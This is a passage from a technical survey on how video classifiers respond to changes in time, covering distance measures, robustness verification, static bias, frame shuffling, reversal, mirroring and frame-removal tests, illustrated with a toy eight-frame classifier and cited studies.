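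Another option is to compare latents, as Wang and colleagues do to bring a generated video close to the original. A latent omits some of the fine detail that a decoder can fill in, so differences in grain or texture count for less. However, if the latent is a grid, the distance probably levels off once an object has moved far enough to occupy entirely different cells, much as it does for pixels. Wang and colleagues also penalise differences in colour statistics that don't depend on position. That penalty alone would increase if the white square were deleted, but not if it were moved within the frame.

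Researchers can also train a distance to respond to time. *Generative Action Tell-Tales* (2025) does this to judge human movement in generated videos. On real clips held out from training, its score for departure from real actions rose as more frames were shuffled or reversed. Training included similar corruptions, so some of this sensitivity came from that training. A second score, for smoothness, did not detect when frames were replaced by copies of the first one, because identical neighbouring frames do not differ. This matters for counterfactuals because the nearest answer in two rows of the first table is an object that stands still.

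### When an event happens

Unlike an image, a video can change label because the same event happens earlier or later. With the slope classifier, a step to the right halfway through the clip adds 8 to the score, while the same step between the first two frames or the last two adds only 3.5. Suppose the object steps left, right and left again, so its positions are 3, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 2. The score is 1, so the label is "right", although the object ends up to the left of where it began. If the object makes the same movements in the same order but steps right two frames later, the positions are 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 2, the score is −1, and the label is "left".

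Some distances allow for shifts in time. A common one is dynamic time warping, which Zaidi and colleagues list among the measures of realism for time series. It matches the frames of two clips in order, but it can match one frame to several neighbouring frames in the other clip. If $c(i,j)$ is the squared difference between frame $i$ of one clip and frame $j$ of the other, the cost of the best matching up to that point is

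$$D(i,j) = c(i,j) + \min\bigl\{D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\bigr\}$$

and the distance is the square root of $D$ at the last pair of frames. For the two clips with the delayed step, this distance is zero. For the clip that moves from 1 to 8 and its reversal, warping brings no reduction at all, and the distance remains 12.96.

Time warping therefore ignores a delay but not a change of direction, which matches how most people would compare the clips. However, the delay changed the label. If delays add nothing to the distance, a search could move an event from the start of a clip to the end and treat the result as identical to the original. Limiting how far apart in time the matched frames can be, or adding a small penalty for each frame of delay, would keep the distance small for short shifts but not for long ones.

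Moltisanti, Wray and colleagues (2017), in *Trespassing the Boundaries*, tested how much a clip's start and end times affect trained classifiers, without editing any frames. They used clips of actions, such as opening a door, that earlier researchers had cut from first-person recordings of people handling objects. They moved the start and end of each clip by up to two seconds, in steps of half a second, and kept the new clips whose overlap with the original was at least 0.5. Overlap is the time the two clips share divided by the total time they cover.

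The effect was largest on the dataset whose clips fitted the actions most tightly, where 742 original clips yielded 16,691 shifted ones. A neural network classified 93.5% of the originals correctly but only 83.8% of the shifted clips. The accuracy of a classifier with hand-designed motion features fell from 85.3% to 75.4%. On two other datasets, accuracy dropped by between 1.6 and 4.3 percentage points. When Moltisanti and colleagues added shifted clips to the network's training data, its accuracy rose to 86.6% on shifted clips but fell to 92.3% on the originals.

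These shifts were comparable to the disagreement between people. When five annotators marked where the same actions began and ended, their clips overlapped by 0.63 on average. Moving a cut also adds or removes footage, so timing alone doesn't explain the whole drop. Current classifiers may also be less sensitive than the ones tested. But some clips evidently lie so near the decision boundary that starting the recording at a slightly different moment moves them across it. A method that always keeps the original first frame can't show this, and might present an elaborate change in movement when a small shift in the recording would have changed the classification.

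### Frames between the samples

Most classifiers receive only some of a clip's frames, which also changes the boundary. Suppose a version of the slope classifier receives frames 1, 3, 5 and 7 of the eight. Its weights are −3, −1, 1 and 3, and the original clip's score is 20. In the nearest clip on its boundary, the object is at 4 in all four sampled frames. The distance is 4.47, compared with 6.48 for the full classifier, because only four frames need to change.

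This calculation leaves the other four frames unchanged, so the object's positions in the full clip are 4, 2, 4, 4, 4, 6, 4 and 8. A viewer sees the object jump back and forth, but the classifier receives only the frames in which it is at position 4. If the sampling started one frame later, the classifier would receive positions 2, 4, 6 and 8 and still output "right", so the counterfactual works only for one choice of starting frame.

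Wang and colleagues' emotion classifier takes every second frame, so something similar could happen there. However, their generator produces all the frames together, which tends to keep neighbouring frames consistent. A simple check is to start sampling one frame later and see whether the new label remains.

Sampling can also make different movements indistinguishable. If a wheel with one marked spoke makes three quarters of a turn clockwise between two sampled frames, the frames are the same as if it had made a quarter of a turn anticlockwise. The two videos may differ greatly between those frames, but a classifier can't label them differently if its input is identical. Wider gaps between sampled frames create more such pairs. A TimeSformer might receive eight evenly spaced frames from a ten-second video, which leaves gaps of more than a second.

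Some classifiers choose their frames at random. The neural network that Moltisanti and colleagues tested, for example, averages its scores over up to 20 randomly chosen frames. If a clip is near the boundary, its label can therefore change from one run to the next. The boundary is in effect a band in which either label is possible, so one run that gives the new label is weak evidence that a counterfactual video has crossed it.

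### Measured distances to the boundary

Few studies have measured how far real videos are from a video classifier's decision boundary. Most come from robustness verification, which tries to prove that no small change to an input can alter its label. Wu and Kwiatkowska call the distance to the nearest input with another label the maximum safe radius. This is also the distance to the nearest counterfactual if the counterfactual can have any other label and doesn't have to be plausible.

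Any changed video with a new label gives an upper bound on this distance. A lower bound requires a proof that no video closer than the bound has a new label. Wu and Kwiatkowska base their proof on a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much a score can change per unit of distance. For the slope classifier that constant is $\sqrt{42}$, about 6.48, so a video with a score of 42 must change by at least 42/6.48, or about 6.48, for its score to reach zero. This bound equals the exact distance because the score is a weighted sum. For a deep network, they search a grid of changed flows, starting near the original, with points close enough together that the constant rules out an undetected label change between them.

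One test used a classifier that extracts features from each frame with an image network and then processes them in order with a recurrent network. For one video of a hammer throw, the lower bound on the distance to the nearest video with a different label reached 52.95 after 1,000 iterations. The upper bound was 5,670.31, more than 100 times as large, and came from a changed version of the video that the classifier labelled as front crawl with 99.86% confidence. Computing the gradient for a single frame took about half an hour.

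In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) verify classifiers by computing a set that contains every output a network could produce when each pixel varies within a given limit. If the original label scores highest throughout that set, no change within the limit can alter the classification. They tested ten four-frame clips of handwritten digits, allowing changes of 1/255, 2/255 and 3/255 of the full brightness range. At every limit they verified seven clips, in under 40 seconds each on average. The other three remained undecided because the computed set also included outputs the network could not produce.

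For the seven verified clips, any counterfactual has to change at least one pixel by more than 3/255. Moving the white square by a single pixel changes 20 pixels by the full 255/255, so the proof doesn't establish whether even that movement would change the label.

Limits of this kind also let every pixel in every frame vary independently. Varghese, Wicker and Lomuscio (2026), in *Hybrid Robustness Verification for Spatio-Temporal Neural Networks*, argue that this misrepresents video, where a sticker on a road sign appears in one frame after another. They require the same change across consecutive frames, which greatly reduces the number of independent values. A colour clip of 30 frames at 32 by 32 pixels has 92,160 values, but only 3,072 can vary independently if every frame has to change in the same way. When a group of inputs $r$ changes together by at most $\epsilon$, a first-layer output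 can change by at most

$$\epsilon \sum_{r} \Bigl|\sum_{i \in r} w_i\Bigr|$$

where $w_i$ is the weight of input $i$. Adding the weights within each group before taking absolute values lets positive and negative weights cancel, so the bound is tighter.

The slope classifier's weights add up to zero, so its score can't change if all eight positions have to shift together, but it can change by up to 16 if each position can vary by 1 independently. Requiring the same change in every frame makes proofs easier, but it also excludes changes in movement, which counterfactual videos are often meant to show.

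Varghese and colleagues could still verify only small limits. One of their classifiers distinguishes five actions at 32 by 32 pixels and labels 74.4% of clips correctly. With shared changes confined to a patch, they could prove that the label was correct and stable for 61.9% of clips at a limit of 0.0001, but for only 19.4% at 0.001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, both limits are smaller than one brightness level in ordinary video, about 0.004.

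For larger networks, searching for small changes that alter the label is often more practical than a proof, but it gives only an upper bound on the size of the smallest such change. *Robustness Evaluation for Video Models with Reinforcement Learning* describes keeping the changes small as a key difficulty, and notes that the time dimension adds considerably to the computation. The method trains two cooperating agents, one to find sensitive regions of the picture and the other to find sensitive moments.

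Tumlin and colleagues know of only one earlier formal verification of video classifiers, but Varghese and colleagues list a few more, including work on geometric changes with larger networks. NNV3 does not yet handle attention, which all of Wang and colleagues' target classifiers use. No one appears to have published a lower bound on the change needed to cross those classifiers' decision boundaries, so we don't know how much smaller the changes in Wang and colleagues' counterfactual videos could have been.

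## Whether video classifiers use motion and frame order

The nearest video across a decision boundary also depends on which features the classifier has learned to use. If the classifier recognises a golf swing by the golf course, the nearest counterfactual for a golf clip has different scenery and can keep the same swing. An image method could nearly produce this edit by changing the background in one frame and carrying the change through the rest. Time would matter only because the new background has to stay consistent across frames.

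Wang and colleagues' method fixes the first frame, so it can't easily show whether a classifier uses motion at all. That requires other tests, and researchers have measured static bias, a classifier's reliance on features visible in single frames, in several ways.

### How much one frame gives away

A classifier learns whatever predicts the labels in its training data, and a single frame is often enough to predict them. In *Is Appearance Free Action Recognition Possible?*, Ilic, Pock and Wildes (2022) trained an image network on single frames from UCF101, a set of clips showing 101 actions. It got 65.6% right, where guessing would get about 1%. Sports were generally easier than body movements such as lunges and push-ups, probably because a pool table or a pitch shows which sport is being played.

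Varshney and colleagues used Something-Something V2, a set of 174 actions in which people handle everyday objects. Many of the classes differ only in direction or outcome, such as opening and closing, so a single frame of a half-open drawer could come from a video of either action.

*Rethinking Spatiotemporal Feature Learning* (2017) tested how reversing clips affects I3D, a network that uses convolution over space and time. After training on clips in normal order, I3D was equally accurate on normal and reversed clips from Kinetics, a large collection of human actions, but less accurate on reversed clips from an earlier version of Something-Something. Whether I3D uses the direction of time can therefore depend on its training data.

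Li and Vasconcelos (2019), in *REPAIR*, measured how much of a dataset static features can solve. They took features from a network trained on still images and fitted a linear classifier that predicts the action from them. The static bias of the dataset is

$$B = 1 - \frac{R^*}{H(Y)}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the labels, meaning the uncertainty about a clip's class before seeing the clip, and $R^*$ is the lowest average cross-entropy that the linear classifier can reach. Four equally common classes have an entropy of 2 bits. If the static features reduce the uncertainty to half a bit, the bias is 0.75.

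Li and Vasconcelos then gave each clip a weight and alternated between refitting the linear classifier to the weighted clips and adjusting the weights to favour clips it got wrong. Billiards clips ended up with low weights, and clips of people pushing each other ended up with high ones. Keeping only the clips with the highest weights produced a dataset that was harder to classify from single frames.

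They trained three networks on these reduced datasets and on random samples of the same size. Averaged across three collections of clips, accuracy was lower on the reduced datasets by 19.8 percentage points for a network that averages per-frame predictions, 13.6 for one that uses differences between frames, and 11.6 for I3D. On UCF101, the frame-averaging network was more accurate than the frame-difference network on the full dataset but less accurate on the half with the least static evidence. These gaps may somewhat overstate the networks' reliance on static features, because a blurred or mislabelled clip also gets a high weight and is hard for any network.

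Trimming clips to the action doesn't solve the problem, because the misleading features are often visible during the action, sometimes on the person performing it (*TRoVe*, 2025).

### Shuffled frames

Shuffling a clip's frames, reversing the clip or mirroring it creates a counterfactual input without a search or a generator. The experimenter knows exactly what changed, although the result is usually not the nearest clip with another label. Shuffling keeps every frame, and so every static feature, but disrupts direction, speed and continuity.

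Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, tested four networks on 1,900 Kinetics clips that all four classified correctly. When they replaced each clip with copies of one of its frames, the networks still classified 62% to 69% correctly. Accuracy was higher when they showed all the frames in random order. This improvement may not come from motion, because 16 or 32 frames also show more poses and objects than one. Choosing only clips that every network got right also probably favoured those with obvious scenery.

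The effect of shuffling frames varied between clips. Over 100 random orders, the classifier never changed its label for a clip of horse riding at a stable. It often mislabeled a clip of someone eating chips in front of a plain wooden wall, where neither the wall nor the hand provides much information about the action.

An unchanged label after shuffling shows that the classifier can give that label without the clip's original frame order. The classifier might still use order in other clips, or use it in this one alongside scenery that was enough by itself. One shuffle is also weak evidence when there are few classes. The slope classifier from the eight-frame example depends entirely on order, yet almost half of the 40,320 arrangements of the original clip keep the label "right", because the scores of an arrangement and its reversal always have opposite signs unless both are zero.

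Some motion also survives shuffling. Hwang and colleagues trained a network on artificial eight-frame videos in which only the direction of movement, one of eight, determined the class. It classified 28.7% of fully shuffled videos correctly, compared with 12.5% expected by chance. They suggest that it used short runs of frames that happened to stay in order. If five frames end up in the order 2, 3, 4, 1, 5, a convolution spanning three frames covers five groups, counting the shorter ones at the ends, and three of them are still in order. On the Kinetics clips, accuracy rose with the share of groups that were still in order.

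If shuffling the frames changes the label, the classifier may have needed the lost motion, or it may have responded to jumps that never occurred in its training data. Comparing two models on the same shuffled clips helps distinguish these explanations, because both models receive the same jumps. *Teaching Time Without Losing General Retrieval* (2026) compared a model that matches videos with text before and after extra training. After the training, the model scored 10.7 and 12.6 percentage points higher on two tests, but with shuffled frames the differences were −0.5 and 0.6 points, so the gain evidently depended on frame order.

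### Reversed clips

Reversing a video keeps every frame next to its original neighbours, so it creates no jumps. It changes the direction of every movement, swaps the beginning and the end, and turns speeding up into slowing down.

The correct label for a reversed clip depends on the action. A door opening becomes a door closing, so the label should change. Waving still looks like waving, so the label should stay the same. Pouring becomes water rising from a glass into a jug, which may not fit any of the classes. An unchanged label is clearly a mistake only for actions like opening a door, where it shows that the classifier did not use the direction of the movement.

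People often can't tell that a clip is running backwards. *Which Way Does Time Flow?* (2025) draws on an experiment in which ten people watched 360 three-second clips in both directions. They misjudged 39% of the reversed clips and 9% of the forward ones. For back-and-forth movements, they were right 61.1% of the time across both directions, compared with 81% to 85% for other kinds of movement.

Reversing a clip can also introduce cues unrelated to its class. In *Retro-Actions* (2019), people chose between ordinary and reversed clips as examples of the same action. For nearly all the selected classes, they accepted the reversed clips about as readily. They preferred the ordinary clips most strongly for "pretending to throw something", apparently because the sudden effort looks wrong backwards. A classifier could change its label for that reason, even though the reversed clip still shows someone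 pretending to throw.

Some experiments compare a network's internal features, rather than its predicted labels, for a clip and its reversal. Li and Vasconcelos did this for I3D on Something-Something V2. The average distance between the two clips' features was 2.04 after training on the full HMDB51 action dataset, 2.08 after training on a random quarter of it, and 2.31 after training on the quarter with the least static evidence.

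*Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) makes a similar comparison for newer networks, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two sets of features point in the same direction. On Something-Something V2, the similarity between a clip's features and those of its reversal was 0.41 for V-JEPA 2, which learns by predicting the features of missing parts of a video. It was 0.62 for VideoMAEv2, which learns to fill in missing pixels, and 0.85 for VideoPrism, which the paper groups with contrastive methods. The three networks ranked the same way on a second dataset, EGTEA. Reversal changes some networks' features much more than others', but a change in features doesn't guarantee a different label, because a classifier's final layer may not use the features that changed.

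### Mirrored clips

Mirroring swaps left and right in every frame but doesn't change frame order, speed or vertical movement. The label "Moving something from left to right" should become "moving something from right to left", while most other labels should stay the same. Ilic and colleagues mirrored random clips during training because the actions in UCF101 don't depend on handedness. This encourages a network to give a clip and its mirror image the same label, so an unchanged label is not evidence that a network trained this way ignores motion.

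A label that changes when a video is mirrored doesn't prove that the classifier uses motion. Mirroring a video of a car driving right reverses both the way the car faces and the way it moves. The classifier could guess the driving direction from the way the car faces in a single frame. Playing the video backwards reverses only the movement, so the car still faces right but moves left. If mirroring changes the label and playing the video backwards doesn't, the classifier is probably using the way the car faces. Mirroring the video and also playing it backwards leaves the car moving right but facing left.

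### Motion without appearance

Ilic and colleagues removed the appearance from videos and kept the motion, the opposite of what shuffling does. To make their Appearance Free Dataset, they began each clip with a frame of randomly coloured pixels. They estimated the optical flow between neighbouring frames of a UCF101 clip and moved the random pixels along it to make each new frame. They filled any gaps this left with pixels from the first frame. Each frame looks like noise on its own, but the action becomes visible when the clip plays.

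An image network classified 1.1% of single noise frames correctly, no better than guessing. The same network got 29.4% right on pictures of the optical flow, which would not have removed appearance because they contain outlines.

Ten people then tried to recognise five actions that are easy to confuse in single frames: swings, lunges, push-ups, pull-ups and jumping jacks. They practised on 20 clips of each kind and could watch each test clip as often as they liked. They got 98.9% right on ordinary clips and 89.8% on noise clips. Ilic and colleagues trained and tested eleven network designs on each kind of video, and accuracy on all 101 actions was on average about 30 percentage points lower on noise clips. Some results, in percent correct, were as follows.

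| | Ordinary, 101 actions | Noise, 101 actions | Ordinary, 5 actions | Noise, 5 actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MViT (attention) | 82.9 | 39.8 | 95.1 | 22.2 |
| X3D M (convolution) | 81.5 | 58.2 | 98.8 | 71.5 |
| Fast (convolution, designed for motion) | 50.5 | 45.9 | 71.4 | 65.7 |
| New network with optical flow | 85.7 | 73.9 | 99.4 | 90.8 |
| People | not tested | not tested | 98.9 | 89.8 |

The new network from Ilic and colleagues has two parts, one that takes the ordinary picture and one that takes computed optical flow. When they gave both parts the picture, accuracy on the 101 noise actions fell by 30.7 points, so the improvement came from the flow and not from having two parts.

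The experiment measures how well each design can learn from motion alone. Because the networks were trained separately on the noise clips, it doesn't measure how much a network trained on ordinary clips relies on motion. People also had a lifetime of experience with human movement, while most of the networks had been pretrained only on still images. In preliminary runs, though, pretraining on Kinetics didn't significantly improve performance on the noise clips.

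### Backgrounds and people

Static evidence of an action can be in the background or on the person. Someone in a swimsuit may not be swimming, and someone holding a guitar may not be playing it. To separate these sources, Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating and Evaluating Static Bias of Action Representations*, cut the people out of test clips and placed them on striped backgrounds. Pasting a motionless person from another clip into every frame then lowered the accuracy of a small Video Swin Transformer, the design that Wang and colleagues' target classifiers use, by a further 5%. A version trained to rely less on backgrounds had a similar drop.

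Li and colleagues reduced the drop to 2% by changing the training data. They trained an image network to recognise actions from single frames and collected the frames it labelled most confidently. They then blended these frames into training clips without changing the clips' labels, so the static evidence predicted the labels less reliably.

Backgrounds still have a strong influence in more recent tests. Kobayashi and colleagues used 32 Kinetics classes that earlier researchers had chosen because frame order helped people recognise them. An ordinary TimeSformer got 80.9% of these clips right. It still got about 62% right, or 77.0% of its original accuracy, when the people were removed and the gaps filled in. When only the people were visible against a plain colour, it got about 19% right, or 23.4% of its original accuracy. The second result is probably lower because plain backgrounds are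 unfamiliar to the network, and the first may partly reflect movement by objects or the camera. Even so, the network relied heavily on surroundings for actions that people recognised better when they saw the frames in order.

One version of their training method, which pushes the classifier's features away from static ones, lowered the background-only figure from 77.0% to 66.5%, but it also lowered accuracy on the ordinary clips from 80.9% to 73.9%. On UCF101, it lowered the background-only figure from 69.2% to 60.9% with almost no loss of accuracy. Static features are sometimes useful evidence, so removing them can make a classifier worse at the task as the dataset defines it.

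### Explanations divided into motion, objects and scenes

Another way to find out what a prediction depends on is to build a classifier that has to use separate kinds of evidence. *Disentangled Concepts Speak Louder Than Words* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduced DANCE, which scores each of many concepts and predicts the action from a weighted sum of these scores. Each motion concept is a typical sequence of body poses, found by grouping similar sequences in the training videos. The object and scene concepts come from a language model's lists of things and places associated with each action. A concept's contribution is its score multiplied by its weight for the predicted action.

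DANCE lost little accuracy by using concepts. It got 87.5% right on UCF101, compared with 88.4% for a classifier built on the same video network without concepts, and it was slightly more accurate than that classifier on two of the four datasets. In a user study, participants preferred its explanations to those of each of three other methods in more than 70% of responses.

Lee and colleagues also ran counterfactual tests by changing inputs and concepts. When they reversed a clip of someone bowing, the prediction became "burpee", and the main contributions came from motions that resemble standing up. In another clip, DANCE mistook a cricket shot for a table tennis shot, largely because of the concept "table tennis club". Switching that concept off corrected the prediction. Because this test changes a value inside the classifier rather than the video, it directly identifies the concept that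 mattered, but not what in the picture produced the concept's score.

The weights can also reveal static bias. On UCF101 clips with replaced backgrounds, DANCE often failed to recognise volleyball spiking. It detected a relevant motion but gave it a weight of 0 for that class. Setting the weight to 1 corrected 98 mistakes and introduced one.

Such explanations have two limits as evidence about video classifiers in general. DANCE explains its own predictions, so explaining an existing classifier would first require replacing its final layers. The motion scores come from the general features of a video network, so a score labelled "swinging" could partly reflect the presence of a golf course. The reversed bow is evidence against this, but it is only one clip.

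### Training on reversed and mirrored clips

Video language models answer written questions about a video. When the questions are multiple-choice, the models work much like classifiers whose classes change with each question, and they often fail to respond to changes in time. *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?* (2026) reports that models shown a reversed time-lapse of a construction site described the building as "being constructed", although it was coming apart on screen.

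Du, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to respond when a video is mirrored or reversed. They first used a text-only language model to judge, from each training question and its answer, whether either change would alter the answer. On a sample of 200 questions, its judgements matched people's 94% of the time. About 80% of the 21,165 video questions depended on direction or order, while the rest concerned things like colour or number.

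During training, the model produces eight answers for the original video and eight for a mirrored or reversed version. Leaving out a small reward for correct formatting, the rewards are

$$R = c + 0.3\,c\,\bar b, \qquad R' = 0.5\,(b + 0.3\,b\,\bar c)$$

For an answer about the original video, $c$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. For an answer about the altered video, $b$ is 1 if the answer differs from the original correct answer when the alteration matters, or matches it when the alteration doesn't matter. The averages over the eight answers are $\bar c$ and $\bar b$. If $b$ is 1 for six of the eight answers about the altered video, a correct answer about the original earns 1 + 0.3 × 0.75, or 1.225.

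When an answer should change, the training accepts any different answer, so it needs no new labels but can reward a wrong answer. Du and colleagues therefore tested the models on 1,507 pairs of videos with known answers, counting a pair as correct only if both answers were right. A model that always gives the same answer to both videos can get half the answers right but no pairs.

On these pairs, training raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available model, from 50.4% to 58.1%. With shuffled frames, the trained model got 13.2%, about chance, so its success depended on frame order. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain. With a smaller version of the model, the method raised pair accuracy from 45.4% to 54.8%, while ordinary training with twice as many answers per question reached 50.2%. Leaving out the reversed videos reduced the method's accuracy to 50.7%, and leaving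 out the mirrored ones reduced it to 53.2%.

The larger model's gains differed by type of question. For reversible actions, such as opening and closing, pair accuracy rose from 70.8% to 81.5%. For the order of two events, it rose from 59.7% to 70.5%, although the training never included videos with their segments swapped. For direction of motion, it rose only from 18.2% to 19.8%, where chance is 6.3%. This may be partly because only 6.4% of the training questions depended on left and right.

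## Removing or freezing frames

Shuffling, reversing or mirroring changes a whole clip, so these tests can't show which moment a label depends on. To find out, one can remove a moment and run the classifier again. A classifier that takes 16 frames can't run on 13, so the three missing frames have to be replaced, and the replacements also change the video. Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues (2024) point out in *REVEX* that the same is true of pixels, which a program can recolour but not delete.

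The slope classifier from the eight-frame example shows how much it matters what replaces a removed frame. The object moves from position 1 to position 8, and the score is 42. If a copy of the seventh frame replaces the last one, the score falls to 38.5. With the object's average position instead, the score is 29.75, and with position 0 it is 14. The last frame therefore seems to contribute 3.5, 12.25 or 28 points, depending on the replacement.

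*Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) removes frames without replacing them. It combines classifiers for every clip length from one to eight frames, so it can score a clip with a missing frame as a shorter clip. A frame's contribution is the average change in score when it is added to sequences of the clip's other frames. If the original classifier accepts only one clip length, the result explains the combined model instead.

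### What goes into the gap

Most methods keep the classifier as it is and choose a filling. Each filling has its own side effect.

| Filling | What it takes away | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black, grey or average frame | Appearance and movement | A flash, and a picture unlike the training data |
| Blurred frame | Fine detail | A sudden loss of focus, while large movements remain |
| Shuffled frames | Order | Jumps and movements that never happened |
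| Blend of nearby frames | Sharp outlines | Faint double images |
| Copy of the nearest kept frame | Movement within the gap | A freeze, often followed by a jump |
| Generated frame | Whatever the generator can't infer | Invented movement, possibly including the evidence just removed |

*Disentangling Where and When* (Vasu, Raffa and Tadepalli, 2026) uses copied frames because they preserve the look of the scene and stop the movement. But a freeze can also affect the label, since it is evidence for "standing still" if that is one of the classes.

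Copying doesn't always remove movement either. If a test keeps only the first and last frames of the slope example, copying the nearest kept frame gives the positions 1, 1, 1, 1, 8, 8, 8, 8 and raises the score from 42 to 56. Copying the most recent kept frame gives seven 1s and an 8, which lowers the score to 24.5. Both rules replace seven small steps with one jump, but the jump happens at different times.

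Wijayasingha (2026), in *Sufficient Frame Subsets for Video Understanding*, measured how much several ways of filling in removed frames changed a classifier's output probabilities. On Something-Something V2, the divergence from the original probabilities was 0.011 for copies of earlier frames, 0.014 for blends of neighbouring frames and 0.019 for black or average frames. Copies also changed the probabilities least on UCF101. This supports the view that copies disturb a classifier less, but a small change doesn't prove that the frames' information was removed. A copy of an almost identical neighbour preserves most of that information, which would also keep the output stable.

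An earlier experiment shows how large the side effect of a freeze can be. *What Makes a Video a Video* (Huang, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2018) tested C3D, a network that uses convolution over space and time. C3D correctly classified 79% of 16-frame clips from UCF101, but only 54% when all 16 frames were copies of one frame. The researchers then trained a generator to turn one frame into a full clip that produces internal features in C3D similar to those of the real clip. The generator received no class labels and no other frames from the clip. Its output reduced the gap from 25 percentage points to 9, and choosing the frame on which C3D was most confident reduced it to 6.

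Huang and colleagues treat those 6 points as an upper limit on how much C3D depends on a clip's motion. The limit seems to cover only motion that the generator can't predict from a still picture. The generator added unrelated movement to yawning clips, but for juggling it added movement around the person, which may have restored the evidence the test was meant to remove.

Classifiers also respond differently to freezes. In *Interpreting video features*, Mänttäri, Broomé and colleagues (2020) compared I3D with a convolutional LSTM, a network that processes frames one at a time and keeps a running memory. For each clip, they searched for a short set of frames that would lower the class score most when altered. On one hand-clapping clip, freezing reduced I3D's score from 0.999 to 0.026, while reversal left it at 0.999. Freezing barely changed the LSTM's score, from 0.996 to 0.997.

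Clapping looks much the same backwards, so the reversal result is unsurprising. The freeze result may mean that I3D needs moving hands to recognise clapping, or that it treats a sudden halt as evidence against clapping. The two networks' results are not strictly comparable, because the program chose frames for each network separately. Unlike I3D, the vision-language models tested in *GenVideoLens* (2026) were almost unaffected by repeated frames when asked to detect AI-generated video, even on questions about continuity between frames. Researchers therefore need to check the side effect of a freeze for each classifier.

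### Necessary and sufficient frames

"The label depends on these frames" can mean two things. Let $A$ be a set of frames in a clip $x$, and let $A^c$ be all the other frames. Let $x_A$ be the clip that keeps $A$ and fills every other place by a fixed rule. With $f$ as the classifier's label,

$$A \text{ is sufficient if } f(x_A) = f(x), \qquad A \text{ is necessary if } f(x_{A^c}) \neq f(x)$$

A set of frames is sufficient if the label stays the same when all other frames are removed, and necessary if removing only that set changes the label. A set is therefore sufficient exactly when the remaining frames are not necessary. Both properties also depend on the rule used to fill in removed frames, so a different rule can change whether a set is sufficient or necessary.

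Suppose someone waves in frames 2 and 3 of an eight-frame clip and again in frames 6 and 7, with their arm down the rest of the time. The classifier outputs "waving" if it detects a wave anywhere. Replacing frames 2 and 3 with copies of the frames beside them removes the first wave, but the label stays the same because of the second. Removing only the second wave doesn't change the label either. Each wave is sufficient for the label but not necessary, while the four frames together are both sufficient and necessary. A test that removes one moment at a time would therefore miss the effect of both waves.

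The opposite happens when a label depends on two moments. For example, a classifier may need both a frame with an intact match and a frame with a broken match to recognise "bending something until it breaks", in which case each frame is necessary but not sufficient on its own.

Price and Damen's averages can't distinguish these cases. In the waving clip, adding either wave first raises the score from 0 to 1, and adding the other changes nothing. In the match clip, the first frame added changes nothing, and the second raises the score to 1. Averaged over both orders, each moment contributes one half in both clips.

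### Separate masks for where and when

A classifier might label a clip "put down plate" because of the plate, the downward movement or both. Vasu and colleagues try to separate these with two masks over an eight-frame clip. The appearance mask $M_a$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel in every frame, and the motion mask $M_m$ has one value per frame.

The appearance mask first mixes each frame $x_t$ with a heavily blurred copy $\tilde{x}_t$:

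$$x_t^{\text{app}} = M_{a,t}\,x_t + (1-M_{a,t})\,\tilde{x}_t$$

Pixels with a value of 1 stay sharp, and those with a value of 0 become blurred. Then each frame with a motion value of 0.5 or lower becomes a copy of the nearest kept frame, including its blur.

A program adjusts both masks together over 500 steps while the classifier stays fixed. The optimization aims to preserve the classifier's original noun and verb, with a penalty only when a mask exceeds a set size. Choosing which frame to copy is all or nothing, so it provides no useful gradient. The program therefore uses the all-or-nothing choice to build the clip, but computes gradients as if it had used a weighted mix of the candidate frames.

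Another penalty links the masks:

$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{FHW}\sum_{t,h,w} M_a(t,h,w)\,\bigl(1-M_m(t)\bigr)$$

Sharp pixels in a discarded frame never reach the classifier, because a copy of another frame replaces that frame. The separation penalty discourages the appearance mask from highlighting these pixels. Highlighting a pixel in a frame with a motion value of 1 adds no penalty.

Vasu and colleagues test space and time separately. For time, they freeze frames one by one, starting with those the motion mask ranks highest, and track the probability of the verb. For space, they blur pixels in the order given by the appearance mask and track the probability of the noun. A faster drop in probability gives a smaller area under the curve and suggests that the mask marks the evidence. They also report how often the label stays the same when only the evidence selected by the mask is kept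 (sufficiency), and how often it changes when that evidence is removed (necessity).

They used Something-Something V2 and two datasets of first-person kitchen recordings, EGTEA Gaze+ and EPIC-Kitchens-55. Their classifiers were TimeSformer and TSM, an image network that passes some features between neighbouring frames. For comparison, they added a motion mask to each of two older methods that produce a single mask.

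| | EGTEA Gaze+ | EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Something-Something V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clips | 400 | 9,385 | 200 |
| TSM: frames kept | 37.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% |
| TSM: label survives with only these frames | 99% | 98% | 13% |
| TSM: label changes without these frames | 82% | 62% | 62% |
| TSM: the same for the better older method | 12% | 21% | 61% |
| TimeSformer: label survives with only these frames | 99% | 96% | 41% |
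| TimeSformer: label changes without these frames | 65% | 29% | 42% |
| TimeSformer: the same for the better older method | 20% | 8% | 48% |

On the kitchen datasets, two or three frames out of eight were nearly always enough to preserve the label. On Something-Something V2, where classes depend more on movement, the mask for TSM kept fewer than two frames on average. These frames often mattered to the decision, but they preserved the label in only 13% of clips. Vasu and colleagues claim in their introduction that their method scores highest for changed labels on all datasets. This is true for TSM, but not for TimeSformer on Something-Something V2.

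Part of the large advantage on the kitchen clips may come from appearance rather than motion. The test of time starts from a clip that the appearance mask has already blurred, and the separation penalty leaves few sharp pixels in the discarded frames. When the test removes the important frames, it replaces them with copies of the nearest remaining frames, which are mostly blurred, so it removes appearance as well as movement. The older methods have no such penalty and keep more of each frame sharp. An ablation on EGTEA fits this explanation, since adding the separation penalty reduced the area under the curve for frozen frames from 0.48 to 0.08. Repeating the test of time on clips with no blur would show how much of the advantage remains.

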